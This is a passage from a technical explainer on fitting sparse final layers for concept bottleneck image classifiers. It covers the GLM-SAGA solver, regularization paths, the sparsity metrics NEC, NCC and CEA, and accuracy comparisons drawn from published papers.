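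This guarantee requires a sufficiently small step size. A rough calculation for 2,048 standardized features and minibatches of 512 puts the limit below 0.09, but Wong and colleagues used 0.1 with those settings in their timing experiment. The solver may still work above the limit, but the guarantee doesn't apply. The guarantee also concerns the average of the weights over all steps, which is nonzero wherever a weight was nonzero even briefly, so it supports the accuracy of the fit more than the count of nonzero weights.

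### From λ-max to a nearly dense layer

Nobody knows in advance which λ will give, say, five weights per class, so GLM-SAGA follows glmnet and fits a whole regularization path, starting with a penalty so strong that every weight is zero.

The smallest λ that sets every weight to zero is called λ-max, and the solver can calculate it without any fitting. When all weights are zero, the biases alone set each predicted probability to the class's share of the training images. The gradient of the loss with respect to a concept's weight for a class is then, up to sign, the class's share multiplied by the concept's average standardized score on that class's images. λ-max is the largest absolute value among these gradients, divided by α.

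On CUB, each of the 200 species makes up about 0.5% of the training photographs. If the strongest pull comes from "yellow head", whose score averages +6 on photographs of Yellow-headed Blackbirds, then the pull is 0.005 × 6 = 0.03, and λ-max is 0.03 / 0.99, or about 0.0303.

From there, Wong and colleagues lower λ to 0.001 of λ-max over 100 values. The values are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so each is about 6.7% below the last, and λ falls to a tenth every 33 fits.

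| Fit | Share of λ-max | λ in the CUB example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.0303 |
| 2 | 93.3% | 0.0283 |
| 34 | 10% | 0.00303 |
| 67 | 1% | 0.000303 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.0000303 |

By default, the package adds one more fit with no penalty at all, which provides a dense layer for comparison.

Each fit starts from the weights of the previous one, which is called a warm start. This saves a lot of time because the best weights usually change little when λ falls by 6.7%. The table of errors can carry over too, because λ appears only in the proximal step and not in the stored errors.

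The path also shows the order in which concepts enter a class. Wong and colleagues suggest treating early entry as a sign of usefulness, and in their examples from ordinary networks, the features that entered first seemed to fit the class better. *Take 5* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) used the order to choose 50 features for a whole model. Its method ran a version of GLM-SAGA with a group penalty until one new feature received nonzero weights, added it to the selection, and restarted the solver to find the next.

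The order in which features enter the model is less reliable among near-duplicates. Wong and colleagues expect highly correlated features to enter together, but at α = 0.99 the L2 term is too weak to ensure this, so one near-duplicate may enter much later than the other or not at all.

### When to stop each fit

GLM-SAGA offers two stopping rules, both with a default tolerance of 0.0001:

- **Weight change.** The solver stops when the weights and biases barely move from one iteration to the next. It squares all the changes, adds them up, takes the square root and compares the result with the tolerance.
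- **Lookbehind.** The solver stops when the training loss hasn't improved by more than the tolerance for a set number of passes through the data.

Wong and colleagues found the weight-change rule sufficient for most problems because the number of nonzero weights had stopped changing by the time it stopped the solver. For ImageNet, where progress varies more between minibatches, they used the lookbehind rule with five passes. The PyPI documentation describes lookbehind as more accurate but usually slower.

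A solver that stops too early can leave too many concepts in the layer, even when the accuracy is almost right. Suppose a concept entered the layer early on the path, but other concepts have since made it redundant. Its weight is 0.02 and should be zero, and the gradient of the penalty exceeds the opposing gradient of the loss by 0.0005. With a step size of 0.1, the weight shrinks by 0.00005 per step and needs 400 steps to reach zero. If the stopping rule compares the weights after every step and little else is changing, the change is already below the tolerance, so the solver stops with the concept still in the layer. The lookbehind rule could also stop too early, because the remaining weight has almost no effect on the loss.

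If the solver stops too early, some weights that should be zero can still be nonzero. On CUB, if one class in four keeps one such weight, a layer that should have 5 weights per class has an average of 5.25. Stopping early can also leave weights at zero that should be nonzero, because some concepts enter only after other weights have adjusted.

The problem probably gets worse toward the dense end of the path, because λ falls a thousandfold while the tolerance stays the same. At the last λ in the CUB example, the penalty alone moves a weight by about 0.000003 per step, so a useless weight of 0.01 takes more than 3,000 steps to reach zero. Larger values of λ produce the very sparse layers, and they remove useless weights faster.

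The solver can set the right weights to zero long before the other weights reach their final values. *"Active-set complexity" of proximal gradient* (2017) analyzes how many steps this takes for the full-gradient version of the method. But the solver cannot directly detect when it has reached that point. A practical check is to repeat the fit with a stricter tolerance and see whether the number of zeros changes.

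### Timings

Wong and colleagues compared GLM-SAGA with glmnet on CIFAR-10, using 2,048 features from a ResNet-50. Each run fitted a path of 100 λ values at α = 0.99, going down to 0.0001 times λ-max, which was lower than in their other experiments.

| Training examples | glmnet, minutes | GLM-SAGA, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 2,000 | 7 | 13 |
| 3,000 | 25 | 17 |
| 4,000 | 39 | 19 |
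| 5,000 | 58 | 22 |
| 50,000 | 776 | 33 |

glmnet is faster up to 2,000 examples, since GLM-SAGA needs a certain number of steps to converge however small the dataset is. With all 50,000 examples, glmnet takes nearly 13 hours and GLM-SAGA about half an hour. That is roughly 20 seconds per value of λ, compared with the 4 hours that a standard optimizer took for one. On ImageNet, with more than a million examples and 2,048 features, GLM-SAGA fits the whole path in about 6 hours.

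glmnet ran on a six-core processor and GLM-SAGA on a GPU, a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the hardware. The GPU was only 10–20% busy during these runs, which may partly explain why fifty times as many examples took less than four times as long.

Newer CPU software is faster mainly for group penalties. Yang and Hastie (2024), in *A Fast and Scalable Pathwise-Solver for Group Lasso and Elastic Net*, report that their package adelie is 3 to 10 times faster than the next fastest package on such problems. For the plain lasso, adelie's documentation on R-universe, *An Introduction to adelie*, gives computation times similar to glmnet's. GLM-SAGA therefore probably keeps its advantage on large datasets for the penalty that most concept models use, which treats each weight separately.

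## Choosing a model on the path and counting its concepts

A regularization path contains dozens of layers, from an empty one to a nearly dense one, but a paper usually presents only one or a few. Some researchers choose by accuracy and others by the number of nonzero weights. They also count concepts differently, so "five concepts" can describe very different models.

### Three selection rules

Wong and colleagues choose the sparsest layer whose validation accuracy is within 5% of the best, so the number of weights depends on the task. It is 20 to 30 per class on ImageNet and can be below 10 for classifiers of toxic comments. Compared with the dense layer, test accuracy fell by 1.8 percentage points on ImageNet and by 5.9 on a ten-class subset of Places365, but rose by 4.4 for a detector of insulting comments.

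Oikarinen and colleagues choose λ so that each model has 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class, a range where they found that decisions were still interpretable and accuracy was still good. They report that this is 0.7% to 15% of all weights, but 25 weights per class would be about 20% on CIFAR-10, which has 128 concepts. The range is also loose for comparing methods, because one model can have 40% more nonzero weights than another when both are within it.

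Srivastava and colleagues require every method in their comparison to reach exactly the same number of weights per class, so only the accuracy can differ. This rule suits a comparison between methods better than the other two, but a target of 5 weights per class may be generous for ten classes and tight for a thousand.

### NEC and the two accuracy figures based on it

As a formula, the Number of Effective Concepts is:

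NEC = (1/C) × Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[wᵢⱼ ≠ 0]

C is the number of classes, and wᵢⱼ is the weight from concept j to class i. The bracket equals 1 if that weight is nonzero and 0 otherwise. The count excludes biases. The weights in this example are invented.

| Concept | Red-winged Blackbird | Yellow-headed Blackbird | Belted Kingfisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| yellow head | −0.40 | 0.90 | 0 |
| red shoulder patch | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
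| black body | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.35 |
| shaggy crest | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| blue-gray back | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| pointed bill | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| **Nonzero weights** | **4** | **2** | **3** |

The layer has nine nonzero weights and three classes, so its NEC is 3. A weight of 0.04 counts as much as one of 0.90.

If A(n) is the test accuracy of the layer with an NEC of n, the two accuracy figures are:

- ANEC-5 = A(5)
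- ANEC-avg = [A(5) + A(10) + A(15) + A(20) + A(25) + A(30)] / 6

Srivastava and colleagues chose 5 because a user can easily inspect that many concepts. ANEC-avg mostly reflects longer lists, since five of its six terms come from layers with at least 10 weights per class. On CUB, the label-free model has an ANEC-5 of 53.51% and an ANEC-avg of 69.11%, so its accuracy at the other five levels averages about 72.2%.

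The upper levels are also hardly sparse when the concept list is short. De Santis and colleagues got only 35 concepts from the label-free method on ISIC2018, the skin-lesion dataset with seven classes, so a layer with 30 weights per class would be almost dense.

### Pruning to an exact count

No value of λ on a path is likely to give an NEC of exactly 5. Srivastava and colleagues get there in three steps:

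1. They fit layers for 50 values of λ, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from λ-max down to λ-max/500. Each value is about 12% below the last, compared with 6.7% on the 100-value path described earlier.
2. They take the layer whose NEC is closest to the target.
3. They set its weights to zero, starting with the smallest in absolute value, until the NEC matches the target.

Suppose two neighboring layers on the path for CUB's 200 classes have NECs of 4.1 and 5.6. The second is closer to the target of 5. It has 1,120 nonzero weights, so 120 must be pruned to leave 1,000. If the closest layer instead had an NEC of 4.8, the procedure as described couldn't raise it to 5, because pruning only removes weights.

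Their description doesn't include refitting the remaining weights, and the small matrix above shows why that can matter. Reducing its NEC from 3 to 2 by pruning removes the three smallest weights (0.04, 0.06 and 0.25). The Yellow-headed Blackbird then loses "black body" and depends on "yellow head" alone.

Now take a photograph of a Yellow-headed Blackbird with its head in shadow. Its standardized scores are +0.2 for "yellow head", +0.1 for "red shoulder patch", +2.0 for "black body" and 0 for "pointed bill". With all biases at zero, the class scores are:

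| Class | Before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow-headed Blackbird | 0.680 | 0.180 |
| Red-winged Blackbird | 0.605 | 0.605 |

The prediction changes to the wrong species. Both birds are black, so before pruning, "black body" raised their scores by similar amounts and had little effect on the choice between them. Pruning removed the concept's weight for one bird but kept it for the Red-winged Blackbird. A refit could have corrected this by lowering the remaining weight.

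Pruning also has an effect in the opposite direction. The pruned layer comes from a slightly weaker penalty than a layer that reaches the same count through the penalty alone, so its remaining weights have shrunk less. Its reported accuracy could therefore be slightly lower or higher than that of the other layer.

Two experiments suggest that how many weights are removed matters most. Srivastava and colleagues reduced several CUB models to the five largest weights per class and checked how many predictions changed. In their own model, which already had an NEC of 5, 0.12% of predictions changed, or about seven of the roughly 5,800 test photographs, so accuracy can't have changed by more than that. In the label-free model, which had no such limit before, 49.21% of predictions changed.

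Wong and colleagues ran a similar test on ImageNet. They took layers that used more than ten weights per class and kept only the ten largest for each class. Accuracy fell from 72.24% to 69.78% for a standard ResNet-50, and from 59.99% to 45.82% for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes to images.

Removing a tenth of the weights, as in the CUB example, is a much smaller cut, and under an L1 penalty a slightly larger λ would often have removed the smallest weights too. A cut of this size probably makes little difference to most published figures. Pruning is riskier for a layer whose weights are all of similar size, because its smallest weights are not negligible. Reporting the NEC before pruning would show readers how large the cut was.

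### What the average hides

An NEC of 5 is an average across classes, so individual classes can use more or fewer than five concepts. For example, if 190 bird species have 4 nonzero weights each and the other 10 have 24 each, the NEC is still 5. Srivastava and colleagues plotted the distribution for their CUB and Places365 models. Most classes have around five nonzero weights, and a small number have more.

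One of their published explanations shows this for a single class. The photograph is of a Bobolink, and its five largest contributions are:

| Concept | Contribution | Running share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| black v on the back | 4.30 | 65.0% |
| black and white striped head | 1.94 | 94.3% |
| black head and back | 0.27 | 98.3% |
| small round body | 0.07 | 99.4% |
| NOT white stripes above the eyes | 0.01 | 99.5% |
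| all other concepts | 0.03 | 100% |

The remaining 0.03 can only come from other nonzero weights, so Bobolink has at least six, which is more than the NEC. But the NEC is higher than the number of concepts that mattered for this photograph, since the first two make up 94% of the score.

Class sizes can also make the distribution uneven. All classes share one λ, and the loss pulls a weight away from zero in proportion to the class's share of the training images, as the calculation of λ-max showed. Common classes therefore tend to get more concepts. On ISIC2018, the model of De Santis and colleagues learned a richer set of concepts for melanocytic nevus (an ordinary mole) than for the rarer dermatofibroma, and they suggest class imbalance as the reason. CUB has about 30 training photographs of each species, so the differences there probably depend more on how hard a species is to tell apart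 from its relatives.

### Counting contributions instead of weights

De Santis and colleagues object that NEC limits how many concepts a model with few classes can use. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 distinct concepts. But images of a single class can differ widely. ImageNet's pineapples, for example, may be peeled or growing in a field, and recognizing both may take many concepts even if each photograph takes only a few.

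Their alternative, the Number of Contributing Concepts (NCC), counts how many concepts are needed to cover a set share of a class score. For one image and one class, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Take the absolute value of each concept's contribution to the class score.
2. Sort the results from largest to smallest.
3. Add them up from the top until the sum reaches a share τ of the total.
4. Record how many concepts that took.

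NCC averages this number over all images and classes. De Santis and colleagues set τ to 0.95. If we treat the remainder as one small contribution, the number for the Bobolink is three concepts at τ = 0.95 and two at τ = 0.80.

At τ = 1, NCC equals NEC. Full coverage requires every nonzero contribution, and because standardized scores are almost never exactly zero, each nonzero weight produces one on every image. The count for each class is therefore its number of nonzero weights, regardless of the image, and averaging over classes gives NEC. In a model with a per-image mask, many scores are exactly zero, so NCC would be lower than NEC even at full coverage.

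At any lower τ, NCC can't exceed the NEC of the same layer, so a layer with an NCC of 5 normally has more than five weights per class. This leaves room for a larger vocabulary:

| Dataset | Classes | Concepts available | Used at NCC = 5 | Used at NEC = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 200 | 278 | 271 | 253 |
| ISIC2018 | 7 | 73 | 47 | 29 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 2,648 | 2,572 | 2,343 |

The vocabulary grows by 62% on ISIC2018 but by only 7% on CUB and 10% on ImageNet. The objection to NEC therefore matters mainly for datasets with few classes. The 47 concepts on ISIC2018 need at least 47 nonzero weights, so the layer's NEC is at least 6.7.

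A weakness of NCC is that most of the terms in its average concern classes the model didn't predict. On CUB, 199 of the 200 counts for each photograph are for species the model didn't choose, and the explanation of the predicted species could use more or fewer than 5 concepts. De Santis and colleagues mention that NCC can be computed for the predicted class only. The 5% of contributions that NCC leaves uncovered can also matter. If the absolute contributions to a class score add up to 10, the count can omit concepts worth 0.5 in total, which is enough to decide between two classes with similar scores.

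*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses two counts per image. Its model finds unnamed concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites image features as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each class score is an exact sum of concept contributions, but their weights change with the image, so the model has no fixed final layer on which to compute NEC.

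One of their counts includes every concept active anywhere in the image. The other includes only the concepts needed to cover 80% of the positive contributions, and is much smaller. The first count can be large because the limit on active concepts applies to each position in the image separately. The last block of their ResNet-50 model allows 16 concepts per position, so with the usual grid of 7 × 7 positions, up to 784 of its 16,384 concepts could be active in one image.

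Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also found a few concepts in the earlier layers of their models that are active in every image. Deleting these concepts sharply reduces accuracy, so the models do use them, but they add to every image's concept count without helping a reader see what distinguishes that image from others.

### A joint score for accuracy and vocabulary

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models*, combine accuracy and the number of concepts into one figure, Concept-Efficient Accuracy (CEA):

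CEA = accuracy / (log_k m)^β

Here m is the total number of concepts in the model, and k is the base-2 logarithm of the number of classes, rounded up. This is the fewest yes-or-no concepts that could give every class its own pattern. Eight such concepts have 256 possible patterns, so k = 8 for CUB's 200 classes. A model with exactly k concepts has a CEA equal to its accuracy, and each additional concept lowers the CEA relative to accuracy. The exponent β controls the size of this reduction, and Zhao and colleagues set it to 0.25.

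LaBo, for example, has 10,000 concepts on CUB and an accuracy of 66.8% in their tests. The base-8 logarithm of 10,000 is about 4.43, and raising it to the power 0.25 gives about 1.45. Dividing the accuracy by 1.45 gives a CEA of 46.1%. If LaBo could drop half of its concepts without losing accuracy, its CEA would rise to 47.0%. An extra 1.3 points of accuracy would have the same effect, so the penalty for a long list is mild.

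The ranking of models by CEA depends on β. On CUB, Zhao and colleagues' model has an accuracy of 70.1% and a CEA of 53.3%, while Res-CBM, a smaller model, has 59.1% and 46.9%. These figures imply about 500 concepts for the first model and 190 for Res-CBM. With β = 1, both would have a CEA of about 23.4%.

Zhao and colleagues criticize NEC for requiring changes to training, whereas CEA works on any finished model. But the nonzero weights of a finished model can also be counted, and only reaching a chosen NEC takes a new fit. CEA doesn't depend on the number of weights per class, so a dense layer and a layer with five weights per class get the same CEA if they have the same concepts and accuracy. Since the dense layer is often more accurate, it tends to get the better CEA. The CEA formula also fails for two classes, because k is then 1 and a logarithm can't have base 1.

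### When two papers both report five concepts

The table shows how much "five" can vary on a dataset with 200 classes.

| What equals five | Distinct concepts the model can use |
|---|---|
| Weights per class, in a sparse layer | up to 1,000 |
| Weights per class, in a dense layer | 5 |
| Concepts covering 95% of a class score, averaged over images and classes | the whole list |
| Concepts covering 80% of the positive contributions, per image | the whole list |
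| Concepts left on by a mask, per image | the whole list |

Srivastava and colleagues compare the first two rows directly, at the same NEC. One of their baselines, LM4CV, has a dense final layer, so they could give it an NEC of 5 only by reducing the entire model to five concepts. Its explanations of three different bird photographs all list the same five, including "Broad tail that is shorter than other pelican species". Its accuracy on CUB is then 3.63%, which reflects the tiny vocabulary at least as much as the quality of the concepts.

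Schrodi and colleagues aim to keep the count in the last row low. It is a stricter measure than five concepts for a single class because it covers all classes at once.

The choice between NCC and NEC changes the reported accuracy even when the model and concepts are the same. De Santis and colleagues found that their model was more accurate at NCC = 5 than at NEC = 5, by 1.0 points on ImageNet, 1.2 on CUB and 3.4 on ISIC2018.

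## Accuracy as the number of weights per class falls

With about 30 weights per class, a sparse layer on concept scores is usually between zero and five percentage points less accurate than a dense layer on the same scores. At five weights per class, the drop in accuracy depends mainly on how researchers trained the concept layer. On CUB, one model loses almost no accuracy when reduced to five weights per class, while another with the same backbone loses 19 percentage points.

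### Sparse layers on unnamed features

Wong and colleagues measured this loss of accuracy on ordinary networks, before anyone applied their solver to concept scores. For images they used a standard ResNet-50 and a robust one that resists adversarial changes. For text they used the language model BERT. They chose each sparse layer by the 5% rule described earlier.

| Task | Dense | Sparse | Change |
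|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard | 74.03% | 72.24% | −1.79 |
| ImageNet, robust | 61.23% | 59.99% | −1.24 |
| Places-10, standard | 83.30% | 77.40% | −5.90 |
| Places-10, robust | 80.20% | 77.80% | −2.40 |
| Sentiment of sentences | 91.51% | 90.37% | −1.14 |
| Toxic comments | 83.33% | 82.47% | −0.86 |
| Obscene comments | 80.41% | 77.32% | −3.09 |
| Insulting comments | 72.72% | 77.14% | +4.42 |

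Wong and colleagues write that sparse layers generalized better on toxic comments, but this is true of only one of their three comment detectors, the one for insults.

The largest loss, on the ten scene classes of Places-10, probably comes from the selection rule, which always takes the sparsest layer within the tolerance. When Wong and colleagues kept only the ten largest weights per class in the dense Places-10 layer, its accuracy was 83.60%, slightly higher than with all its weights, so ten features per class are enough for this task.

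### The label-free model at 25 to 35 weights per class

Oikarinen and colleagues made the same comparison with named concepts. They fitted sparse layers with 25 to 35 weights per class on both the concept scores and the backbone's features. In an appendix, they added a dense layer on the concept scores, which completes the four combinations of sparse or dense layers with concept scores or backbone features.

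| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | CLIP ResNet-50 | CLIP ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 |
| Training data of the backbone | image-text pairs | image-text pairs | CUB | ImageNet | ImageNet |
| Features, dense layer | 88.80% | 70.10% | 76.70% | 48.56% | 76.13% |
| Features, sparse layer | 82.96% | 58.34% | 75.96% | 38.46% | 74.35% |
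| Concept scores, dense layer | 87.50% | 67.93% | 74.25% | 48.25% | 74.09% |
| Concept scores, sparse layer | 86.40% | 65.13% | 74.31% | 43.68% | 71.95% |

The two dense CIFAR results for features come from earlier work, so small differences in setup may affect them. The results in the last row are averages over three training runs, with standard deviations between 0.05 and 0.29 points.

The ImageNet row for features agrees well with the older experiment by Wong and colleagues. Sparsity lowers accuracy by 1.78 points here and by 1.79 points in their experiment, although the two ResNet-50s differ in accuracy by about two points.

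### Loss from the concept layer and loss from sparsity

The sparse label-free model is 2.4 to 5.0 points less accurate than the standard network with its dense layer. It differs from that network in two ways, since it adds a concept layer and makes the final layer sparse. A model with a dense final layer on concept scores can be used to measure the two losses separately. The drop from the standard network to this model is the loss from the concept layer, and the further drop to the sparse model is the loss from sparsity.

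| Dataset | Concept layer | Sparsity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.30 | 1.10 | 2.40 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.17 | 2.80 | 4.97 |
| CUB | 2.45 | −0.06 | 2.39 |
| Places365 | 0.31 | 4.57 | 4.88 |
| ImageNet | 2.04 | 2.14 | 4.18 |

Two datasets can have the same total accuracy loss for different reasons. Nearly all of the loss on Places365 comes from sparsity, so a longer list of concepts would recover most of it. A longer list wouldn't help on CUB, where the dense layer is no more accurate than the sparse one.

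Part of the loss in the "concept layer" column may come from having fewer concepts than backbone features, whatever the concepts are. In the label-free model, each concept score is a weighted sum of the backbone's features, so a dense layer on the scores also computes weighted sums of those features. Any classifier it can represent could also be represented by a dense layer on the features themselves. It can represent fewer classifiers if there are fewer concepts than features, as on CUB (211 concepts, 512 features) and CIFAR-10 (128 concepts, 1,024 features).

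On ImageNet, however, the model has 4,505 concepts and only 2,048 features. Unless the concept scores miss some direction in the features, a dense layer on them could reproduce the original classifier exactly, and the loss of 2.04 points must come from the fitting. ImageNet's standard final layer was trained together with the backbone, while the dense layer on concept scores was trained later, on fixed features. Places365 also has more concepts than features, but only slightly (2,202 against 2,048). Both of its dense layers were trained after the backbone, and the loss is only 0.31 points.

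The split of the accuracy loss between the two changes also depends on which comes first. Making the CIFAR-100 layer sparse before introducing concepts lowers accuracy by 11.76 points, and switching from features to concept scores then raises it by 6.79. The total change is the same, but in this order the concept layer appears to help.

### Why sparse concept scores can beat sparse features

At the same number of weights per class, the label-free model is more accurate than a sparse layer on raw features on CIFAR-10 (by 3.44 points), CIFAR-100 (6.79) and Places365 (5.22), but less accurate on CUB (by 1.65) and ImageNet (2.40). Oikarinen and colleagues call the two kinds of model comparable, which is fair on average but hides the differences between datasets.

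The backbone had already learned the task's classes for CUB and ImageNet, but not for the other three datasets. Training on a set of classes shapes a network's features to suit them, so 30 features are nearly enough to recognize each class. A network trained on ImageNet's objects has no such features for Places365's scenes. The evidence for "kitchen" is likely to be spread over hundreds of features, and a sparse layer can't use most of them.

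A concept layer combines features from the whole backbone into each concept score before the sparsity penalty applies, so a class can use few concepts and still draw on many features. If a scene class depends equally on 100 features, a sparse layer applied directly to them with 30 weights for that class can use at most 30. If a concept score is already the sum of all 100, the sparse layer needs only one weight to use them all.

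The advantage of concepts over features can't come from having more inputs to choose from, because there are fewer concepts than features. CIFAR-100 has 824 concepts and 1,024 features, and CIFAR-10 has eight times as many features as concepts.

### From thirty weights to five

Srivastava and colleagues measured accuracy with as few as five weights per class. They compared their own model, VLG-CBM, with the label-free model, LaBo and LM4CV, all on the ResNet-50 version of CLIP. Each table cell gives ANEC-5, the accuracy at five weights per class, followed by ANEC-avg, the mean accuracy over six levels from 5 to 30 weights per class.

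| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLG-CBM | 88.55 / 88.63 | 65.73 / 66.48 | 60.38 / 66.03 | 59.74 / 62.70 |
| Label-free | 84.05 / 85.43 | 56.52 / 62.24 | 31.35 / 52.70 | 52.88 / 62.24 |
| LaBo | 78.69 / 82.05 | 44.82 / 55.18 | 41.97 / 59.27 | 24.27 / 45.53 |
| LM4CV | 53.72 / 69.02 | 14.64 / 36.70 | 3.63 / 15.25 | 3.77 / 26.65 |

LaBo and LM4CV work only with CLIP, so the comparison on other backbones has just two concept models. The last row is the standard network with a dense layer.

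| Model | CUB, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| VLG-CBM | 75.79 / 75.82 | 73.15 / 73.98 |
| Label-free | 53.51 / 69.11 | 60.30 / 67.92 |
| Dense layer on features | 76.70 | 76.13 |

With five weights per class, VLG-CBM's accuracy is 0.9 percentage points below the standard network's on CUB and 3.0 points below it on ImageNet. The label-free model is 23.2 points below on CUB and 15.8 points below on ImageNet. On Places365, VLG-CBM reaches 41.84% with five weights per class and averages about 42.5%. The dense layer on features reached 48.56% on the same dataset in experiments by Oikarinen and colleagues.

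Srivastava and colleagues also tested the CUB model on Waterbirds, a dataset of CUB's birds pasted onto new backgrounds. VLG-CBM with five weights per class and the standard network both scored 69.83%, so limiting the weights caused no additional loss of accuracy there.

ANEC-avg includes the accuracy at five weights per class, which makes the difference between using few and many weights look smaller. Removing that term leaves the average over 10 to 30 weights. The table shows how far accuracy drops from that average at five weights.

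| Dataset and backbone | Label-free | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 6.9 | 0.9 |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.6 | 6.8 |
| CUB, ResNet-18 | 18.7 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 11.2 | 3.6 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 9.1 | 1.0 |

On ImageNet with CLIP, the two accuracy curves appear to cross. The label-free model is almost seven points behind VLG-CBM at five weights per class, but with more than five it averages slightly higher, at 64.1% against 63.3%. However, the label-free model's published ANEC-avg is 62.24% on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. One of these figures could be a copying error, in which case the curves may not cross. None of these results has error bars, because Srivastava and colleagues found that repeated runs took too much compute, so a difference of less than a point means little.

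### Why one curve is steep and the other flat

If each concept score is only weak evidence for a class, a model needs many of them so that their errors partly cancel out. Suppose each concept favors the right class over one rival by half a standard deviation of its noise, and the noise is independent between concepts. The right class's lead across n concepts is then 0.5 × √n standard deviations of the combined noise. The rival scores higher about 13% of the time with 5 concepts, but only 0.3% of the time with 30. If each concept instead favors the right class by two standard deviations, 5 concepts reduce the rival's chance to a few in a million, and more concepts add nothing measurable. Real concept scores have correlated errors, so long lists help less, but accuracy still rises gradually with weak concepts and levels off early with strong ones.

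The label-free model's scores are closer to the weak kind. They approximate CLIP's similarities, which vary across all images regardless of class. The "yellow head" score is high for several species, and CLIP isn't very reliable on details of plumage.

VLG-CBM's scores are stronger because its labels depend on the class. To label a training photograph, the object detector looks only for the concepts that the language model listed for that photograph's class. If "black v on the back" is listed only for Bobolink, the label can be positive only on photographs of Bobolinks. A concept layer trained on such labels learns something close to a Bobolink detector, so the prediction layer can identify the class with fewer than 30 concepts. De Santis and colleagues criticize this labeling as a source of information leakage.

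The accuracy cost also depends on the backbone. A ResNet-18 trained on CUB already separates the 200 species, so the concept layer can easily learn class-like scores from its features. CLIP's features separate the species less well, and with them VLG-CBM loses 6.8 points of accuracy when each class has few weights. A flat accuracy curve therefore shows that a few scores are enough to identify a class, but not that those scores measure what their names describe.

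### Dense methods cut to five concepts

LM4CV's final layer is dense, so five weights per class means five concepts for the whole model. The model has to distinguish 200 classes on CUB, or 1,000 on ImageNet, using only five numbers per image. Accuracy is still 53.72% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, but it is 3.77% on ImageNet. A sparse layer with the same number of weights can use a different five concepts for each class, and CUB's 211 label-free concepts give about 3.3 billion possible sets of five.

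LM4CV's accuracy rises only slowly as concepts are added. It averages 17.6% on CUB and 31.2% on ImageNet over 10 to 30 concepts. These results show how the method performs under an unusually tight limit on the number of concepts, since it was not designed to work with five.

LaBo's final layer was also dense, but Srivastava and colleagues replaced it with a sparse one fitted on LaBo's concept scores. The LaBo results in the table therefore come from its concepts with an elastic-net layer, not from the published LaBo model. On CUB, LaBo's concepts do better than the label-free ones at every level the table summarizes, but they do worse on the other three datasets.

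A dense layer can also fail if someone keeps only its largest weights and deletes the rest without refitting. On CUB, keeping the five largest weights per class changed 81.40% of LaBo's predictions and 98.34% of LM4CV's. Wong and colleagues found the same problem with unnamed features. Their dense ImageNet layer's accuracy fell from 74.03% to 58.46% with its ten largest weights per class, while the sparse layer still reached 69.78%. For sentiment, the sparse layer reached 90.37% with five features, but the dense layer reached only 53.10% with its five largest weights, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

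The features contained the necessary information in both cases. The dense layer's weights worked only in combination with all the others. Fitting with a penalty adjusts the remaining weights for the absence of the rest.

### Newer comparisons with a dense layer

In *Show and Tell*, Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025) compare sparse and dense layers on concept scores that also record where in the image a concept appears. To train their model, SALF-CBM, they draw a red circle at each point of a 7 × 7 grid on every training image and use CLIP to measure how well each concept fits the circled spot. They pool the resulting maps, for example by averaging, to get one score per concept. SALF-CBM uses the same backbones as the label-free model.

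| Dataset | Features, dense | Features, sparse | SALF-CBM, dense | SALF-CBM, sparse | Cost of sparsity in SALF-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 76.70% | 75.96% | 76.21% | 74.35% | 1.86 |
| Places365 | 48.56% | 38.46% | 49.38% | 46.73% | 2.65 |
| ImageNet | 76.13% | 74.35% | 76.26% | 75.32% | 0.94 |

Sparsity lowers accuracy less for SALF-CBM than for the label-free model, by 1.9 points on Places365 and 1.2 points on ImageNet. But Benou and Riklin Raviv reused the label-free model's λ and didn't match the number of weights per class. The same λ can leave a different number of nonzero weights when the concept scores differ, so some of the difference may come from SALF-CBM having more nonzero weights per class.

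The dense SALF-CBM result on ImageNet, 76.26%, also supports the earlier suspicion about the label-free model's 2.04-point loss. It shows that a dense layer on concept scores can match the original network's accuracy on ImageNet with the same backbone and a similar number of concepts.

On ImageNet, SALF-CBM's sparse layer is more accurate than a sparse layer on the backbone's features, even though the backbone was trained on the ImageNet classes. Benou and Riklin Raviv found a larger advantage with a vision transformer, also trained on ImageNet. Training on the task therefore makes features more suitable for a sparse layer, but not always better than concept scores.

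In *CI-CBM* (Javadi, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2026), the sparse layer is slightly more accurate than the dense one in five of six settings. The model learns new classes in phases and keeps no images of earlier classes. The accuracies below are averaged over the phases, with each phase covering all classes seen so far. The backbone is a ResNet-18, trained on ImageNet for the CIFAR-100 test and on Places365 for TinyImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes.

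| Dataset | Phases | Dense | Sparse | Nonzero weights in the sparse layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 68.4% | 68.8% | 4.84% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 68.6% | 68.8% | 5.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 68.3% | 67.8% | 7.02% |
| TinyImageNet | 5 | 46.5% | 48.6% | 2.06% |
| TinyImageNet | 10 | 47.0% | 48.7% | 2.43% |
| TinyImageNet | 20 | 47.0% | 48.5% | 3.36% |

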